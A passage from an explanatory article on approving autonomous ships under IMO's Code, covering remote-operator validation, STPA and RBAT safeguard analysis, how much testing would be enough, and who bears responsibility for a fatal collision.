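| Preliminary design development | Describes the ship and how it will operate, and identifies the main risks | The description covers how people monitor the ship and intervene |
| Preliminary design approval | Assesses the risks in detail and plans the tests | A summary divides tasks between people and software, so that the flag state can evaluate the operators' workload |
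| Testing and simulation | Tests the systems and then the whole ship | Remote operators take part in validation |
| Final approval | Shows that the ship meets the agreed requirements | The company sets out training needs and operating restrictions |
| Operation | Keeps to the conditions of approval | The flag state may review the arrangements when they change |

The company can use simulations, but they should not replace full-scale tests. A ship may begin work during testing with a provisional certificate, for a limited period and area. During this period it should have extra safeguards, such as operating in a different mode from the one planned for the finished ship.

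Under paragraph 9.12.2, remote operators should be "actively involved" in validating the systems in "real-case scenarios" before certification, to ensure that the systems are usable and operationally sound. This should reveal problems such as inaudible alarms and buttons that operators can't find. But a company could satisfy the paragraph by letting operators try the system and asking what they think, without checking whether they notice when it fails to detect a boat. The Code's list of points for the test plan includes unexpected inputs, system failures and fallback states, but not operator performance.

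Under paragraph 6.4.2, a flag state that has approved a ROC's operators to control one ship may need to review its assumptions when the company adds a second, because an operator responsible for both could face emergencies on both at once.

Each ship that a ROC operates should also have its own document setting out the minimum staff. A ROC with several ships needs a master plan for its watches, and every flag state that issued one of those documents should approve the plan. This should prevent a company from telling two governments that the same operator is giving their ship full attention. This approval wouldn't determine how many ships one operator can supervise.

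### Tracing one bad takeover with STPA

Among the risk assessment methods to which the Code refers is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts using it look for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation, even if every component works. Zhang and colleagues call such commands "Human-UCAs" when a person gives them (UCA stands for unsafe control action). For each command, the analysts consider what would happen if the person:

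- failed to give it when it was needed
- gave it when it was not needed
- gave it too early or too late
- stopped it too soon or kept it going too long
- gave the wrong kind of command or the wrong amount

Suppose an operator can take control from the software by pressing a button, and two ships are meeting head-on at equal speeds. When they are 1.5 miles apart, the autonomous ship begins a 45-degree turn to starboard, which would take it past the other ship at a distance of 0.57 miles. After it has turned 10 degrees, a sensor fails and the system asks the operator to take over. The operator presses the button immediately, intending to look at the traffic next.

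On this ship, taking control cancels the software's manoeuvre and holds the present heading. The ship stops turning after 10 degrees, and if the other ship does nothing, the two will pass 0.13 nautical miles (about 240 metres) apart. The operator took control too early, before choosing a turn to replace the cancelled one.

The analysts then ask why a sensible operator might do this. The training simulator may finish any turn already under way. The screen may show clearly that the operator has control, but not that the turn has stopped. Or operators may press the button to silence an insistent alarm. Each reason suggests a different correction, so blaming "human error" would do little to help the designer.

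The analysts might turn this into a safety rule that, after a takeover, the ship continues its current manoeuvre until the operator enters a new order. They would have to analyse this rule too. If the operator took over because the ship was turning towards a boat it had not detected, completing the turn would cause the accident. The operator therefore needs a quick way to stop the turn, and the team should test both cases.

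System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits new kinds of ships because it doesn't need a long accident record. An STPA study in Zhang and colleagues' review identified about 51% more scenarios for the operator in direct control than for the supervising operator. That suggests analysts should pay close attention to what happens after the operator takes direct control. But a count of scenarios doesn't show how often any of them will occur, so STPA can't supply the catch rate in the fleet calculation.

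### When RBAT counts a person as a safeguard

The Code also refers to the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). EMSA contracted DNV to develop it between 2020 and 2024, to help European governments analyse and approve preliminary designs. Its users describe what the ship automates, identify hazards, examine the safeguards, evaluate the remaining risk and decide what else to do about it. EMSA says one of the method's strengths is that it doesn't need probabilistic estimates.

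RBAT has rules for when a safeguard counts, rather than a figure for how often supervisors catch problems. Kvinnesland and colleagues distinguish active supervision, in which a person watches continuously, from passive supervision, in which the person waits for a request. To claim active supervision, a company has to include the duty in its job descriptions, procedures and routines. In many scenarios, choosing passive supervision lowers the effectiveness rating of the safeguards by one level.

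An alarm from the system that failed doesn't count as an independent safeguard, because the fault may disable the alarm too. A supervisor can catch an error that sets off no alarm only by actively comparing sources such as the camera, radar and chart. For each accident scenario, only one safeguard may depend on this kind of comparison. More generally, the number of human safeguards can't exceed the number of independent ways the person can detect the problem.

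A second operator adds little protection if both operators rely on the same information. Suppose one operator misses 10 errors in 100. If a second operator's failures were independent of the first's, the pair would miss only 1 in 100. But if 8 of those 10 missed errors don't appear on any screen in the control room, the second operator can catch only the other two, so the pair still misses about 8 in 100.

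Kvinnesland and colleagues illustrate the method with a faulty voyage plan. The navigation system should first detect that the plan is invalid and hold position. If it doesn't, a separate system that monitors for groundings and collisions should prompt it to hold position or take evasive action. Next, the operator might notice the danger on the camera, radar or chart and intervene. The last safeguard is a grounding alarm from the electronic chart. If the operator doesn't respond to it within a set time, the ship holds position by itself.

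The example rates these safeguards as highly effective together. They work well when the operator is late to respond, because the ship acts if nobody answers. But if the operator relies on the chart, the last two safeguards are less independent, since a position error like the Royal Majesty's could both mislead the operator and prevent the alarm.

A kayak may be a bigger problem for an autonomous ship than another ship is. Ships are more common and can carry more people, but several safeguards can prevent a collision with one. A kayak may not show up on radar, in which case no radar-based collision alarm would sound, and even a slow collision could kill the person in it.

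The weakest part of RBAT is how a safeguard qualifies. Users judge whether it would work, survive the original failure, remain independent and give the operator a fair chance of success. They answer yes or no, and they answer yes if they feel confident. Kvinnesland and colleagues advise them to be cautious early on and to write down their assumptions for later testing. This is reasonable for a preliminary design, but if nobody tests the assumptions, an operator can still count as a safeguard only because a group of experts felt confident early on.

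### What would count as passing?

IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* identifies the lack of clear requirements as the main obstacle to developing autonomous ships. IACS adds that without specific hardware and software requirements, nobody can clearly define or properly carry out verification and validation. It is still working on a recommendation on suitable risk assessment techniques.

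The gap is at least as wide for people. Under the Code, an autonomous ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be, and the company and flag state agree on how to evaluate that. Two flag states could therefore accept very different evidence about operators. To compare them, they would need measures like these:

| What the Code provides for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Operators can verify how the system is behaving | What share of errors without an alarm they have to notice |
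| They get "ample time" before assuming control | How long they may take to understand the traffic |
| They can take over without risk to the task | How many takeovers may create a new danger |
| They take part in validation | How many operators, how tired, and in what conditions |
| The flag state may review a second ship | How much performance may fall before it refuses |

Anyone setting a threshold would also have to specify how much testing is enough. To be 95% confident that operators catch at least 90% of such errors, a tester would need 29 trials without a miss, or 46 with one. Showing a 99% rate would take 299 trials without a miss. The tester would have to repeat this for fog, night and heavy traffic, because a good average can hide a bad result in fog. Testing only one operator would also provide little evidence about how well others perform.

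Planted errors are a poor test if operators expect them. A company could mix a few into ordinary simulator watches, among many sound manoeuvres, and count both missed errors and needless overrides. Such a programme would be slow and expensive, but a company that can't afford it could instead design the ship so that its safety doesn't depend on operators catching errors.

### Who answers for a fatal collision?

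*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) works through an invented accident in which the operator has no chance to act. The operator is remotely controlling a crewless cargo vessel and sees that it will hit a crewed ship unless it changes course or speed. Before the operator can give an order, the data link fails and the vessel's software takes over, as designed.

It is raining heavily, and salt covers the autonomous ship's camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The neural network that combines the sensor data can't classify another vessel in time, so the ship doesn't turn. The other vessel's crew expect it to follow the COLREGs and realise too late that it won't. Several of them die in the collision.

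The software was the safeguard against losing the link to the remote operator, but it depended on cameras that were dirty. Human supervision and the software could also fail for the same reason, since heavy rain can both weaken a satellite signal and obscure a camera lens.

Porter and colleagues separate four meanings of "responsible". A person or thing can be a cause of an accident. A person can also have a duty that goes with a role, be legally liable, or be morally responsible. Software can be a cause and can have tasks, but they argue that it can't bear legal or moral responsibility. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, had a practical choice, and could foresee the consequences.

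| Who | Act or omission | Was there a practical choice? | Could they foresee the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Sent no order to turn | No, the link had failed | Yes |
| Remote operator | Perhaps gave the other ship no warning | Yes, if another way to reach it existed | Yes |
| Owner | Did not maintain the cameras | Probably | Probably |
| Manufacturer | Decided the system was safe to install | Probably | Open to argument |

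*Adapted from Porter and colleagues' discussion of the case.*

So the operator isn't to blame for the missing order, but might be for not warning the other ship, for example through a coastal radio station. Porter and colleagues assume that a civil claim against the manufacturer succeeds. They warn that in practice blame tends to fall on the person closest to the accident, who becomes a "moral crumple zone" shielding everyone else. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver faced criminal liability. The driver had been negligent, but engineering failures were also well documented.

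Porter and colleagues' case doesn't mention a master, but under the Code the vessel would have one. It seems unfair to hold that master responsible for a decision that a neural network made in seconds while nobody ashore could reach the ship. The master could neither see the decision nor stop it, so at least one condition for moral responsibility is missing.

Defenders of command responsibility can reply that masters have always answered for things they didn't see. If an officer misjudges a crossing while the master is asleep, people will still ask whether the master gave clear orders, left a rested and competent officer in charge, and made it easy to call for help. Similarly, the master of the crewless vessel would answer for taking it into heavy rain with dirty cameras, which it would depend on if the link were lost, rather than for the network's failure to recognise a ship.

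British law contains a similar idea. Porter and colleagues explain that if a ship breaks the COLREGs, its owner and anyone responsible for its conduct can be criminally liable unless they took all reasonable precautions. A master could use that defence by showing that the cameras were clean at departure and that the ship had passed a test of sailing without its link.

The reply is convincing only if the master had real authority over those precautions. A master can question a doubtful officer and take over the watch, but can't question a neural network to find out what it will fail to recognise. The master has to know the condition of the cameras and the limits of the software, and be able to keep the ship in port without the company overruling the decision. Under IMO's Code, the company's safety system should maintain the master's overriding authority. Software should also be traceable to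 the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it, and they should have their own mechanisms for accountability. Naming a master doesn't make that person responsible for a manufacturer's poor choice of training images.

Porter and colleagues also propose tests for whether a duty is fair. The duty should be clear, suited to the circumstances, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. If an operator always had to be ready to take over any of six ships, that duty would fail the last two tests whenever two ships needed help at once.

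This makes approval a moral question as well as a technical one. If a company's risk assessment relies on an operator to catch errors that don't show up on any screen, the ship would sail with one safeguard fewer than its papers list. After a collision, those papers would make it look as though the operator had failed.
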